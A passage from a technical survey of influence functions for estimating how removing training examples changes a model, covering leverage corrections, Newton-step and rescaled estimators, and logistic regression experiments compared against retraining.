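| 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 8% |

A value of 1 for $\lambda/n$ means that the penalty supplies as much curvature as the data do in an average direction.

### Why the ranking survives

The same algebra shows how much leverage differs between examples. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives

$$1-h_i=\frac{1}{1+c_i\gamma_i}.$$

Because $x_i$ is nearly independent of $H_{-i}$, the quantity $\gamma_i$ averages over many directions and is close to $v$ for every example, with deviations of about $1/\sqrt d$. For squared loss, all the leverages therefore converge to one value, which preserves the ranking of examples by influence. In an unpenalised regression with half as many parameters as examples, influence functions would estimate every effect at about half its true size, but a researcher who checked only the correlation with retraining would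 see nearly perfect agreement.

In logistic regression the curvature $c_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ still varies. If $v=4$, the influence function captures 50% of the effect of an example with a fitted probability of 0.5, 74% at a probability of 0.9 and 96% at 0.99. Unequal shares can change the order of two examples, but here only if their true effects have the same sign and differ by less than a factor of two. Effects on a given test example usually vary far more widely, so most swaps are between examples that are close together in the ranking. This fits the simulations by Zou and colleagues, in which Kendall's tau was still 0.88 with an average leverage of about 0.69.

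Zou and colleagues warn that an example with a large effect could look unimportant because its leverage is high. Their theorem allows for this, but their assumptions make an extreme case unlikely. With Gaussian features of this kind, all examples have nearly the same $\gamma_i$, so in logistic regression no example can have a leverage far above the rest. Dropping the Gaussian assumption would not change much by itself. The part of El Karoui's proof that removes one observation does not use that assumption. It requires only that well-behaved functions of the features stay close to their typical values. The length of a feature vector is one such function, so the feature vectors in his theory also all have similar lengths.

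Real feature vectors often differ in length, which makes rankings less reliable than the theory suggests. Doubling the length of $x_i$ quadruples $\gamma_i$. With squared loss, an increase from 1 to 4 lowers the captured share from 50% to 20%.

### How true effects are distributed across a training set

Cui applies the leave-one-out formula to every example at once to find the distribution of true removal effects over a training set. The result does not involve the influence function's estimates. It applies to a ridge-penalised linear model with independent standard Gaussian features, a smooth convex loss and labels that depend only on the true score. Cui defines an example's effect as $n$ times the squared distance the parameters move when the example is removed, in a parametrisation where that quantity stays finite as $n$ grows.

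In the proportional regime, the histogram of these effects converges to a fixed curve that one can compute numerically from a few equations. The guaranteed rate is slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, averages over the training set deviate by about $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 examples. Simulations with 4,000 parameters already matched the curve well. Most examples had a small or moderate effect, and the number of examples fell quickly as the effect grew larger.

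The formula behind the curve is simple. The effect of example $i$ is approximately

$$\ell_i'(s_i)^2\times V,$$

where $V$ depends on the Hessian and is the same for all examples. High-dimensional Gaussian features are so alike in length and orientation that only the slope of the loss at the fitted score distinguishes one example from another.

For logistic regression, the size of that slope is $q_i$, the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong label. The distance that the parameters move is therefore proportional to $q_i$. The influence function multiplies it by $1-h_i$, which makes its estimate proportional to

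$$\frac{q_i}{1+v\,q_i(1-q_i)}.$$

This expression also rises with $q_i$, whatever the value of $v$. So in this limit the influence function ranks the examples correctly by how far their removal moves the parameters, even though it underestimates the distances by different factors. It also underestimates the ratios between the distances. With $v=4$, removing an example with $q_i=0.5$ moves the parameters five times as far as removing one with $q_i=0.1$, but the estimates differ by a factor of only 3.4. (This comparison combines Cui's formula with the share $1-h_i$ and does not appear in the paper.) A correct ranking is not guaranteed for the effect on a particular test example, which also depends on the angle between its feature vector and that of the removed example.

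For squared loss, the effects follow a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. About 5% of the examples would account for 28% of the summed effects. The scale is proportional to the model's mean squared test error, so for the same curvature, the effects vary less in a model that predicts better. Cui's proof does not cover this case because it excludes squared loss and noisy labels. Cui expects the first restriction to be technical and conjectures that the result extends to noisy labels.

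Cui also relates an example's effect to its distance from the decision boundary of the model trained without it. In logistic regression with twice as many examples as parameters, the average effect falls with this distance. At a given distance, most examples have a small effect, but a minority, those on the wrong side of the boundary, have a large one. The gap between the two groups widens further from the boundary. Cui found a qualitatively similar pattern in experiments with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which added artificial examples to a classifier trained on a neural network's features and measured the change in test error.

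### Finite-sample guarantees before 2026

Finite-sample theorems bound the error for a given dataset, whereas limits only describe what happens as $n$ and $d$ grow. Some of these theorems measure a different error, though. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues compare the influence function computed from $n$ examples with the one computed from unlimited data. Their bound depends on an effective dimension that measures the variance of the gradients relative to the curvature, and that equals $d$ when the model describes the data correctly. The squared error is then at most of order $d^2/n$, apart from logarithms and problem-dependent constants. With the distance they use, the squared influence of an average example is $d$, so the relative squared error is at most of order $d/n$. This bound is useful for estimating a property of the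 population, but it does not show whether either version of the influence function matches retraining.

Three earlier works do bound the distance to retraining: *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano and colleagues, 2019), *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh and colleagues, 2019) and *Approximate Cross-Validation* (Wilson and colleagues, 2020). Rubinstein and Hopkins, in their 2026 paper, reduce the main argument to a common form. It uses three constants:

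- $m$, a lower bound on the curvature of the remaining data's loss in every direction and at all parameter values
- $L$, a bound on how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move
- $B$, the length of the longest gradient of a single example

Suppose that $k$ examples are removed. Their gradients add up to a vector of length at most $kB$, so the Newton step has length at most $kB/m$. The gradient would be zero at the end of the step if the Hessian stayed constant. Since it changes, a gradient of up to $\tfrac L2(kB/m)^2$ is left over. Dividing by $m$, as in El Karoui's lemma, bounds the distance to the retrained model:

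$$\text{Newton step error}\le\frac{L\,k^2B^2}{2m^3}.$$

The bound can be very large because it divides by $m^3$. In logistic regression, an example's curvature falls exponentially as its score grows, so without a penalty the curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero. No positive $m$ then exists, and the bound is useless. A ridge penalty guarantees $m\ge\lambda$, but the $\lambda$ that people use in practice tends to be small. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that with the penalty that is best for prediction, the bound scales like $k^2n/d^2$, which grows with the amount of data. For $n=10{,}000$, $d=10$ and $k=1$, the bound is about 100, while the parameter vector's length is only about 1. If the penalty per example is held fixed instead, the bound grows in proportion to $d$ and rises eightfold whenever the penalty is halved.

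Koh and colleagues noticed the problem in 2019, remarking that the penalties in their experiments were small and that influence estimates correlated with the true effects better than their theory predicted. Wilson and colleagues required curvature only in a region around the retrained parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that this doesn't help someone who is trying to avoid retraining, who can't know where that region is without the retrained parameters.

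The proportional theory has a related weakness. Pandey and colleagues point out that the usual assumptions of strong curvature and bounded smoothness for each example's loss rarely both hold when $d$ is comparable to $n$. Zou and colleagues instead get their curvature from a penalty of fixed strength. In the published version of the companion paper's Newton-step bound, Rubinstein and Hopkins find a suppressed factor of roughly the inverse cube of the penalty's curvature. This factor is large when the penalty is weak, so the theorem may then apply only to very large datasets.

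### Local conditions for the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global requirement with two local conditions. They need a lower bound on the curvature only within distance $r$ of the point where the Newton step ends. They also need a bound on how much the Hessian changes along the step, but only in its action on the step itself. Earlier proofs had to control the change of the whole matrix, which is much harder in high dimensions.

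Suppose the second condition limits the leftover gradient to 0.02, and the curvature is at least 0.5 everywhere within $r=0.1$ of the endpoint. In any direction away from the endpoint, the slope starts at −0.02 or higher and rises by at least 0.5 per unit of distance. It is therefore positive beyond a distance of $0.02/0.5=0.04$, and the loss increases from there to the edge of the region. So there is a minimum within 0.04 of the endpoint, and for a convex loss this minimum is the retrained model. If the curvature bound held only within a distance of 0.03, the argument would give no guarantee.

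All of these quantities concern the neighbourhood of a step computed from the trained model, so the theorem doesn't require knowing the retrained parameters in advance. If the loss isn't convex, the theorem still guarantees a local minimum near the step's endpoint, but retraining may reach a different one.

### Error rates for logistic regression

General constants make it hard to see how the error depends on $n$, $d$ and $k$, so Rubinstein and Hopkins work them out for one simple model. It is logistic regression without a penalty, with independent standard Gaussian features and a best-fitting parameter vector of roughly constant length. The labels do not have to come from a logistic model. Both $k$ and $d$ must be far below $\sqrt n$. The following rates for the distance between parameter vectors hold with high probability over the training data, up to logarithmic factors:

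| Removed set | Newton step to retrained model | Influence function to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ random examples (average) | $\dfrac{kd}{n^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)}{n^2}$ |
| Worst choice of $k$ examples | $\dfrac{k^2+kd}{n^2}$ | $\dfrac{k^2+\sqrt k\,d^{3/2}}{n^2}$ |

These rates are tight, meaning that the errors are actually this large. For the earlier case of $n=10{,}000$, $d=10$ and $k=1$, the Newton step's error is of order $10^{-7}$, whereas the older bound was about 100.

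What a user wants to know is how the error compares with the effect. A standard Gaussian feature vector has length of about $\sqrt d$, and so, up to a constant, does the gradient of a typical example. The gradients of $k$ random examples point in unrelated directions, so their sum has length of about $\sqrt{kd}$ instead of $k\sqrt d$. The Hessian has curvature of order $n$ in every direction. The removal therefore moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, and dividing the errors for random removals by this distance gives

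$$\text{influence function: }\frac{k+d}{n},\qquad\text{Newton step: }\frac{\sqrt{kd}}{n}.$$

The influence function's relative error has two sources. The term $d/n$ is the average leverage, so for a single removed example the result agrees with the factor $1-h_i$. The term $k/n$ appears because removing $k$ random examples reduces the total curvature by about that fraction, and the influence function ignores this reduction too. Even a one-parameter model has this second error when much of its data is removed.

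The Newton step's advantage is largest when $k$ and $d$ are far apart. With $d=100$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the rates for removing one example are 0.01% for the influence function and 0.001% for the Newton step, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 random examples, they are 0.02% and 0.01%. When $k$ and $d$ are of the same order, so are the two rates, and the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is more accurate. It then gives only an upper bound on the influence function's error, because the difference between the two estimates could partly cancel the Newton step's own error. For worst-case removals, the theorem shows no advantage once $k$ reaches $d$, because both entries in the table are then of order $k^2/n^2$.

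Both methods are very accurate in these examples, as they are wherever the theorem applies. If $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$, then $(k+d)/n$ is far below $2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.2% for a million examples and 2% for ten thousand. The theorem explains why the Newton step is more accurate than the influence function, but only in a range where few users would notice the difference.

The applications described earlier lie outside that range. Koh and Liang's digit and dog-or-fish classifiers both have thousands of parameters, while $\sqrt n$ is only about 235 for the first and 42 for the second. Their hospital model comes closest, but its 127 features are not far below $\sqrt n$, which is about 141, and a feature that only four patients share is far from Gaussian.

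Rubinstein and Hopkins say they imposed the limit to simplify the proofs and do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly beyond it. For random removals, they conjecture that the same rates hold as long as $k$ and $d$ are at most some constant fraction of $n$. Without a penalty, some such cap is necessary, because logistic regression has no finite solution once a plane separates the two classes perfectly.

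When a single example is removed and $d$ is proportional to $n$, the conjectured relative error is constant for the influence function and about $1/\sqrt n$ for the Newton step. Zou and colleagues' proportional analysis gives the same orders, although for penalised models. Neither theory includes a proof for the case where $k$ also grows in proportion to $n$. In that case, the conjecture implies that the Newton step also misses a fixed fraction of the effect. If $k$ and $d$ are both a tenth of $n$, the conjectured errors are 20% for the influence function and 10% for the Newton step, ignoring constant factors.

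Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that worst-case removals add an error of order $k^2d^{3/2}/n^3$ to the Newton step. Someone choosing which examples to remove could pick ones that all align with a single example that stays in the data. The Newton step would then move that example's score a long way, and its curvature would change too. Newton steps are accurate in high dimensions because the remaining scores hardly move, which would no longer be true. The extra error would outweigh the $k^2/n^2$ already in the table only if $d$ exceeds about $n^{2/3}$.

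All of these rates measure the length of the error in the parameters. The resulting error in a single prediction also depends on direction. It is zero when the parameter error is orthogonal to the test example's features and largest when the two are parallel. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not determine the direction. Zou and colleagues' theorem does so for a new Gaussian test example, because the influence estimate and the true effect then differ only by the factor $1-h_i$, apart from a small remainder.

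## Corrected estimates that account for the removed example's curvature

The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of removed examples, and its estimate for a group is not the sum of its estimates for the members. The corrected estimators published in 2025 and 2026 do add up the members' estimates, but they subtract only part of the group's curvature.

### The Newton step for a group

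The inputs are the trained parameters, the full-data Hessian $H$, and the gradient and curvature of each example in the group $S$. One adds up the gradients, subtracts the group's curvature from $H$ and solves a linear system:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx\Big(H-\sum_{i\in S}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i.$$

A direct solution takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for each removed group, where $d$ is the number of parameters. In generalised linear models, the Woodbury identity, which extends Sherman–Morrison to several examples, replaces the $d\times d$ inverse with the inverse of a $k\times k$ matrix built from leverages and cross-leverages, where $k$ is the number of removed examples. For 100 removed examples and 2,000 parameters, inverting the smaller matrix takes about 8,000 times fewer operations.

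The Newton step is practical for a few groups but not for a search through many, because each group needs its own calculation. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 examples out of 100. With an additive estimate, one can sort 100 scores and take the top five.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins define the rescaled influence function as the sum of the single-example Newton steps. In logistic regression, with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, the procedure is:

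1. Train the model to its minimum and compute $H$, including the penalty's curvature.
2. For each example, solve $Hv_i=x_i$.
3. Compute the leverage $h_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^\top v_i$.
4. Divide the influence estimate $(\hat p_i-y_i)\,v_i$ by $1-h_i$.
5. For a group, add the results for its members.

The influence estimate and the leverage can both be computed from $v_i$, so they require only one product with the inverse Hessian. Suppose an example with label 1 has a fitted probability of 0.8 and $x_i^\top v_i=2.5$. Its leverage is $0.8\times0.2\times2.5=0.4$. The influence function predicts that removing the example lowers its own score by $0.2\times2.5=0.5$. Dividing by one minus the leverage gives the rescaled estimate, $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$.

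Rubinstein and Hopkins report that the correction added negligible running time in all their experiments, which used models with at most 3,294 parameters. At that size, one can store the inverse Hessian explicitly, and computing every leverage then takes about $nd^2$ operations, no more than forming the Hessian. The overhead is much larger with Koh and Liang's iterative method, which solves one linear system per test example, because the leverages require one more system for each training example. With 50,000 training examples and ten test examples, the number of systems rises from 10 to 50,010, although the leverages can be reused for any later test example.

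### Newfluence

Newfluence, the estimator of Zou and colleagues, makes the same correction to the parameters but evaluates the test loss at the corrected parameters instead of linearising it:

$$\ell_0\Big(\hat\theta+\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}\Big)-\ell_0(\hat\theta).$$

In the example above, the influence function predicts that the removed example's own loss will rise by 0.10. Dividing by $1-h_i$ raises this to 0.17, and evaluating the logistic loss at the corrected score gives 0.23.

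For a fresh test example, evaluating the loss instead of linearising it matters less. In the proportional regime, dividing the linearised estimate by $1-h_i$ gives an error bound of the same order as the one Zou and colleagues prove for Newfluence, so most of the improvement there comes from this leverage correction.

Zou and colleagues argue that evaluating a loss takes about as much work as evaluating its gradient. This is fair for a generalised linear model, where only one number, the test example's score, has to change. In a deep network, Newfluence compares less favourably because it would need a separate run of the network for every pair of training and test examples, whereas the linearised method needs one gradient per test example and then only inner products.

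Evaluating the loss also makes the estimates non-additive. One can still add the parameter changes for a group and then evaluate the loss once, but the resulting change in loss is not the sum of the members' individual changes. One can therefore no longer find the group with the largest estimate by sorting individual scores.

### When the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step

Rescaling corrects for each example's own curvature and ignores the curvature that the removed examples share. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the resulting gap for any convex loss. In a generalised linear model, their bound depends on five quantities, each a maximum over examples or pairs of examples:

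- $C=1/(1-h_i)$, the largest correction for a single example
- $\delta=\sqrt{c_ic_j}\,|x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j|$, the largest cross-leverage between two different examples
- $\varepsilon=\sqrt{c_i}\,|x_i^\top H^{-1}g_j|$, the largest estimated effect of removing one example on another's score, weighted by the square root of that other example's curvature
- $a=\|H^{-1/2}g_i\|$, the largest gradient, measured relative to the curvature
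- $\eta=\sqrt{c_i}\,|x_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla f|$, the largest overlap between an example's curvature and the quantity of interest $f$, such as a test prediction

If $k\le 1/(2C\delta)$, then

$$\big|\nabla f^\top(\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rescaled}})\big|\;\le\;k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C)\,(\varepsilon+C a\delta).$$

The factor $k^2$ arises because about $k^2$ pairs of removed examples can interact. The limit on $k$ keeps the group from supplying nearly all the curvature in any direction. For instance, if no leverage exceeds 0.5, the group's share is at most 0.75.

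Rubinstein and Hopkins call the requirement that $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ be small *cross-sample incoherence*. It means that different examples constrain the model in nearly unrelated directions, so removing one hardly changes how much another matters. This can hold even when leverage is high. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 Gaussian features, the average leverage in an unpenalised linear regression is 0.25, but a typical cross-leverage is only about $\sqrt d/n=0.005$.

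Near-duplicates violate the condition because they constrain the model in almost the same direction. For the earlier pair of identical examples, whose leverage and cross-leverage are both 0.4, the theorem applies only when $k$ is at most 0.75, so it does not cover removing both.

Rescaling fails more gradually when the duplicates have low leverage. If each copy has a leverage of 0.009, the theorem covers groups of up to 55 copies. At 55, the Newton step is 1.98 times the influence estimate, but rescaling increases that estimate by a factor of only 1.009. This gap is within the theorem's bound because the bound has grown by a factor of 55 squared. An easy remedy for exact duplicates is to merge them into one example with a larger weight before computing its leverage.

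The condition as published covers every pair in the dataset, but the proof uses only pairs within the removed group. A duplicate elsewhere in the data therefore doesn't invalidate the proof, and a user can check the condition for that group alone.

For linear regression with Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the gap for the $k$ most influential examples is $k\sqrt d/n$ of the rescaled estimate, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 10% for removing 20 examples in the case above. The 2019 theorem by Giordano and colleagues about the plain influence function requires $k$ to be below about $n/d^2$, which is 0.0016 here, so it does not cover even one removal. The newer bound covers only the distance to the Newton step, so for losses other than squared error, the Newton step's own error must be added.

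### The second rescaling

Even without duplicates, rescaling leaves a systematic error when the removed group is large. For example, removing 200 of 1,000 numbers changes their mean by 1.25 times the influence estimate, because the curvature falls from 1,000 units to 800. Each number has a leverage of 0.001, so rescaling raises the estimate by only 0.1%. The error remains because each single-example Newton step omits the curvature lost with the other 199 numbers.

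In their 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac{n}{n-k}\sum_{i\in S}\big(H-\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)\big)^{-1}g_i.$$

They call this the doubly rescaled influence function. In the example, the extra factor is 1.25, which brings the estimate within 0.1% of the true change. The factor adds no computation. It is the same for all groups of equal size, so it does not change their ranking.

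They analyse the correction in the same logistic regression setting as their Newton-step rates, again with $k$ and $d$ far below $\sqrt n$. Relative to the typical size of the effect, the errors for $k$ random examples are, up to constants and logarithms:

| Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Influence function | $(k+d)/n$ |
| Rescaled | at most $(k+\sqrt{kd})/n$ |
| Doubly rescaled | at most $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |
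| Newton step | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |

Dividing by $1-h_i$, the leverage correction, removes the error that comes from the number of parameters. Multiplying by $n/(n-k)$ removes the error that comes from the size of the group, so this factor matters once $k$ is larger than $d$. If the rates also hold for larger groups, removing 10,000 of 100,000 training examples for a model with 100 parameters would give an error of about 10% with or without the leverage correction, and about 1% with both corrections.

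For the worst choice of $k$ examples, the extra factor does not improve the rate. Both rescaled estimates are within about $(kd+k^2)/n^2$ of the Newton step, and the Newton step's own worst-case error is of the same order. These examples are chosen from a Gaussian dataset, where near-duplicates almost never occur when there are many features, so the result does not rule out large errors on real data that contains duplicates.

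A strong penalty makes the extra factor too large, because removing examples doesn't reduce the penalty's curvature. Suppose a ridge penalty supplies as much curvature as the data in the example of the 1,000 numbers. Removing 200 numbers then lowers the total curvature from 2,000 to 1,800. The rescaled estimate is 10% too small, and the doubly rescaled one is 12.5% too large.

### Examples that add curvature in several directions

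A single factor $1-h_i$ is enough only if an example adds curvature in one direction. In a classifier with several classes, the model computes one score per class, and an example can add curvature in as many directions as there are classes minus one. Write the curvature as $B_iB_i^\top$, with one column of $B_i$ per direction, and the gradient as $g_i=B_iu_i$. The leverage becomes a matrix, $M_i=B_i^\top H^{-1}B_i$, and the Newton step is

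$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}B_i\,(I-M_i)^{-1}u_i.$$

This has the same form as the formula for removing a group, so an example with several outputs behaves like several examples removed together. The correction can change the estimate's direction as well as its length. Suppose $M_i$ has a leverage of 0.1 in one direction and 0.8 in another, and the two directions contribute $+1$ and $-0.5$ to the estimated change in a test prediction. The influence function adds these to get $+0.5$. The Newton step gives $1/0.9-0.5/0.2=-1.39$, so the influence function can get the sign wrong even when only one example is removed, if that example has several outputs.

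For ten classes, the correction requires up to nine products with the inverse Hessian per example and the inversion of a $9\times9$ matrix. It is much harder to compute for language models because each token in a text involves a prediction over the whole vocabulary. A text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 could add curvature in up to 25 million directions, and the formulas above do not justify treating its leverage as one number.

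Rubinstein and Hopkins state that the Sherman–Morrison formula also makes rescaling efficient for neural networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, because such networks are piecewise linear. These networks are piecewise linear in their inputs but not in all their weights jointly, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. Even with one hidden layer and one output, an example can add curvature in up to two directions for each active hidden unit. The simple formula is exact if one trains only the last layer or ignores the curvature of the network's output.

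### Leverage from an approximate Hessian

Most influence calculations for neural networks ignore that curvature. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that a network's true Hessian may have no inverse, so researchers usually replace it with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix. The Gauss–Newton matrix treats the network's output as linear in the parameters.

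Damping makes the calculated leverage too small. Suppose an example supplies 80% of the curvature in its own direction and the damping constant equals the total curvature there. The leverage falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the correction factor is 1.67 instead of 5. Damping also halves the influence estimate itself, so the corrected estimate is a sixth of the Newton step, compared with a tenth without the leverage correction. A correction based on a heavily damped Hessian therefore recovers only a small part of the missing effect.

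Methods that keep only the directions with the most curvature have a similar bias. They discard directions that few examples constrain, where a single example often has high leverage. A Hessian estimated from a random sample of the data can instead overestimate leverage. If the sample omits the removed example, the calculated leverage can exceed 1, and the correction then reverses the sign of the estimate.

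Small errors matter most when the leverage is close to 1. Changing it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the correction from 50 to 100.

### Use in deep networks

The published tests of rescaled influence functions and Newfluence do not go beyond logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect logistic regression to be a good model of high-dimensional machine learning in general, but note that rescaled influence functions still require inverting the Hessian, which can be infeasible for very large models. Zou and colleagues describe Newfluence as a first step towards non-convex models.

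Deep networks raise problems that a better treatment of leverage would not solve. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions in language models, points out that their loss is often flat or curved downwards in some directions and that developers rarely train them to the minimum. The Newton step assumes a minimum with positive curvature. (One alternative, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), avoids the Hessian altogether.)

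TRAK, a widely cited attribution method for deep networks, comes closest to using the Newton correction at scale. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), it replaces the network with a linear approximation, randomly projects the gradients onto fewer dimensions and applies an approximate leave-one-out formula. The original paper, *TRAK* (2023), derives that formula from one Newton step for logistic regression and cites the method's effectiveness as evidence that the step is accurate in practice. That effectiveness is weak evidence for the leverage correction, because it also depends on the linear approximation and the projection.

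The projection lowers the leverage. With $m$ projected dimensions and $n$ examples, the average leverage is at most $m/n$, which is 0.04 for 2,000 dimensions and 50,000 examples. Dividing by $1-h_i$ would then change a typical score by about 4%, even if the original network fitted every example almost independently. The correction would be right for the projected model but could be far too small for the original network.

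*Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025) applies a correction based on Newfluence to a deep network that decodes radio signals. It divides each influence score by one plus the example's self-influence. If scores carry a minus sign, as in Koh and Liang's definition, the denominator is $1-g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$. (With a plus sign, the division would shrink the scores further.)

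This version uses the squared gradient in place of the curvature, and the two can differ greatly. In logistic regression, with $q_i$ again the probability given to the wrong label, the squared gradient is proportional to $q_i^2$ and the curvature to $q_i(1-q_i)$. The value substituted for the leverage is therefore a ninth of the leverage for a well-fitted example with $q_i=0.1$, and nine times the leverage for a badly fitted one with $q_i=0.9$. If $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i=2$, the badly fitted example has a leverage of 0.18 but a substitute value of 1.62, so the denominator is negative and the correction reverses the estimate's sign. Mislabelled examples often have a high $q_i$, so this version is least reliable for the examples that someone cleaning a dataset most wants to find.

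A brief search of arXiv found no 2026 test of leverage correction in a deep network, though it could have missed one. It is therefore an open question whether the correction would bring influence estimates closer to the results of retraining such a network.

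## Experiments with logistic regression

Logistic regression is the usual test case for influence estimates because retraining is quick and, with a ridge penalty, always leads to the same minimum. Researchers can remove hundreds of groups of examples in turn, retrain after each removal and compare the actual changes with the estimates. They often get realistic data with many features by running images, texts or sounds through a fixed, pretrained neural network and fitting a logistic regression to its output.

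The experiments agree that influence functions usually underestimate the effect of removal. Researchers disagree about how far one can still trust the ranking.

### Removing large groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the influence function as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, with a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, and removed about 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, and others consisted of examples with similar features, similar gradients, the same label or a high estimated influence on one test example. Removing similar examples together should change a model a lot, because few remaining examples can make up for those removed.

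Koh and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining for a test example's score, its loss, and the total loss on the removed examples, which they call self-loss. Spearman's rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, even though the estimates often differed greatly from the actual effects in size. The estimates were usually too small, so Koh and colleagues suggested that an estimate might serve as an approximate lower bound on the true effect.

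The bound failed for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. Logistic loss flattens as a prediction improves, so a linear estimate exaggerates the drop in loss, and this error runs opposite to the usual underestimate. Koh and colleagues reduced this error by evaluating the loss at the estimated parameters, as Newfluence later did. This helped little with self-loss, for which they recommend the Newton step.

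The Newton step was close to retraining on most of the datasets where it was computed, with larger errors on the hospital readmission data. So most of the influence function's error came from using a Hessian that still included the removed examples. This doesn't show that high dimension caused the error, because group size alone can produce a large underestimate in an experiment that removes up to 25% of the data. For example, the hospital model has far fewer features than patients, and its average leverage is below 0.007. Removing a random quarter of the patients would still cut the curvature by about a quarter, making the true effect about a third larger than the estimate.

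Koh and colleagues calculated each rank correlation over groups of all sizes together, which also makes a high value easier to reach. Removing a group never lowers self-loss, and removing a larger group tends to raise it more, so an estimate based only on group size would get much of the order right.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) provides some evidence that the ranking is harder at a fixed group size. It tests a second-order estimate, which keeps one more term of the expansion in the examples' weights. For groups of similar handwritten digits, this estimate improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15% across group sizes. The ordinary influence function's correlation was therefore at most about 0.87 at each of those sizes, since a correlation can't exceed 1. The comparison with Koh and colleagues is rough because the two experiments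 built their groups differently. For random groups, the second-order estimate helped much more when the groups were large.

### Where the 2019 theory fell short

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ranking was so good. For the removal of several copies of one example, they proved that the Newton step's estimate lies between the influence estimate and

$$1+\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

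times that estimate, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature that the data supply in any direction. Their penalties were small, so this range was very wide and allowed badly wrong rankings. In the experiments, the points nevertheless lay close to a single curve. The correlation generally rose when they increased the penalty, which fits the theory but does not explain why it was already high with a weak one.

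The experiments also include two cases constructed so that the ranking fails. One uses a sample of 120 examples with 60 features each. Pairs of examples were selected for which the Newton step and the influence function predict that removal would shift the parameters in very different directions. A test example was then constructed for which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated across those pairs. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs.

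The other case has only two parameters. The dataset contains many copies of four distinct points, two on each axis, and each group consists of copies of one point. Koh and colleagues chose the points' distances from the origin so that removing more copies increased the correction factor quickly on one axis and slowly on the other. Groups with similar influence estimates could then have very different effects according to the Newton step. The estimates can therefore fail even in a model with two parameters, because a group can supply most of the curvature along one axis.

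Both cases are artificial, so Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. One dataset was about whether a chemical causes a disease. Its labels came from 28 rules, which a program had derived from people's written explanations of example classifications. The influence function almost perfectly ranked the effects on test loss of removing each rule's examples (the Spearman coefficient rounds to 1). The other dataset was about whether one sentence follows from another, and 380 crowdworkers had written sentences for it. The coefficient for removing each worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text.

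The crowdworker model had about 1,800 parameters and 392,702 training examples. That is fewer parameters per example than in any of the five main datasets, yet its correlations were lower, so its ranking was less reliable. The reason is unclear, but a worker's examples may improve some test predictions and worsen others, leaving a small total effect that is hard to estimate.

Koh and colleagues ended by asking why the correlation was so strong on real data, and whether it would also hold for neural networks.

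### Single examples in a simulation

Zou and colleagues tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single training example. They generated Gaussian features and drew the labels from a logistic model, always with twice as many parameters as training examples. For each of 100 test examples, they ranked all the training examples by estimated effect on the test loss and compared this ranking with the one obtained by retraining without each example.

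| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average leverage | Average share captured | Kendall's tau, influence function | Kendall's tau, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average leverages come from the effective degrees of freedom. The share captured is one minus the average leverage, so it is a theoretical prediction, not a measured error. A scatter plot for 500 training examples and the weak penalty confirms that the influence function clearly underestimated the effects, while Newfluence stayed close to them.

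Zou and colleagues ran the simulation with 250, 500 and 1,000 training examples. With the weak penalty, the influence function's tau was 0.88 at all three sizes, so more data didn't improve the ranking. This is expected in the proportional regime, where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.88 therefore means 6% of the pairs are in the wrong order. With 500 training examples, that is about 7,500 of 124,750 pairs. Tau counts a swap between two unimportant examples as much as a swap at the top of the list, so it doesn't show how often the influence function missed the most influential example.

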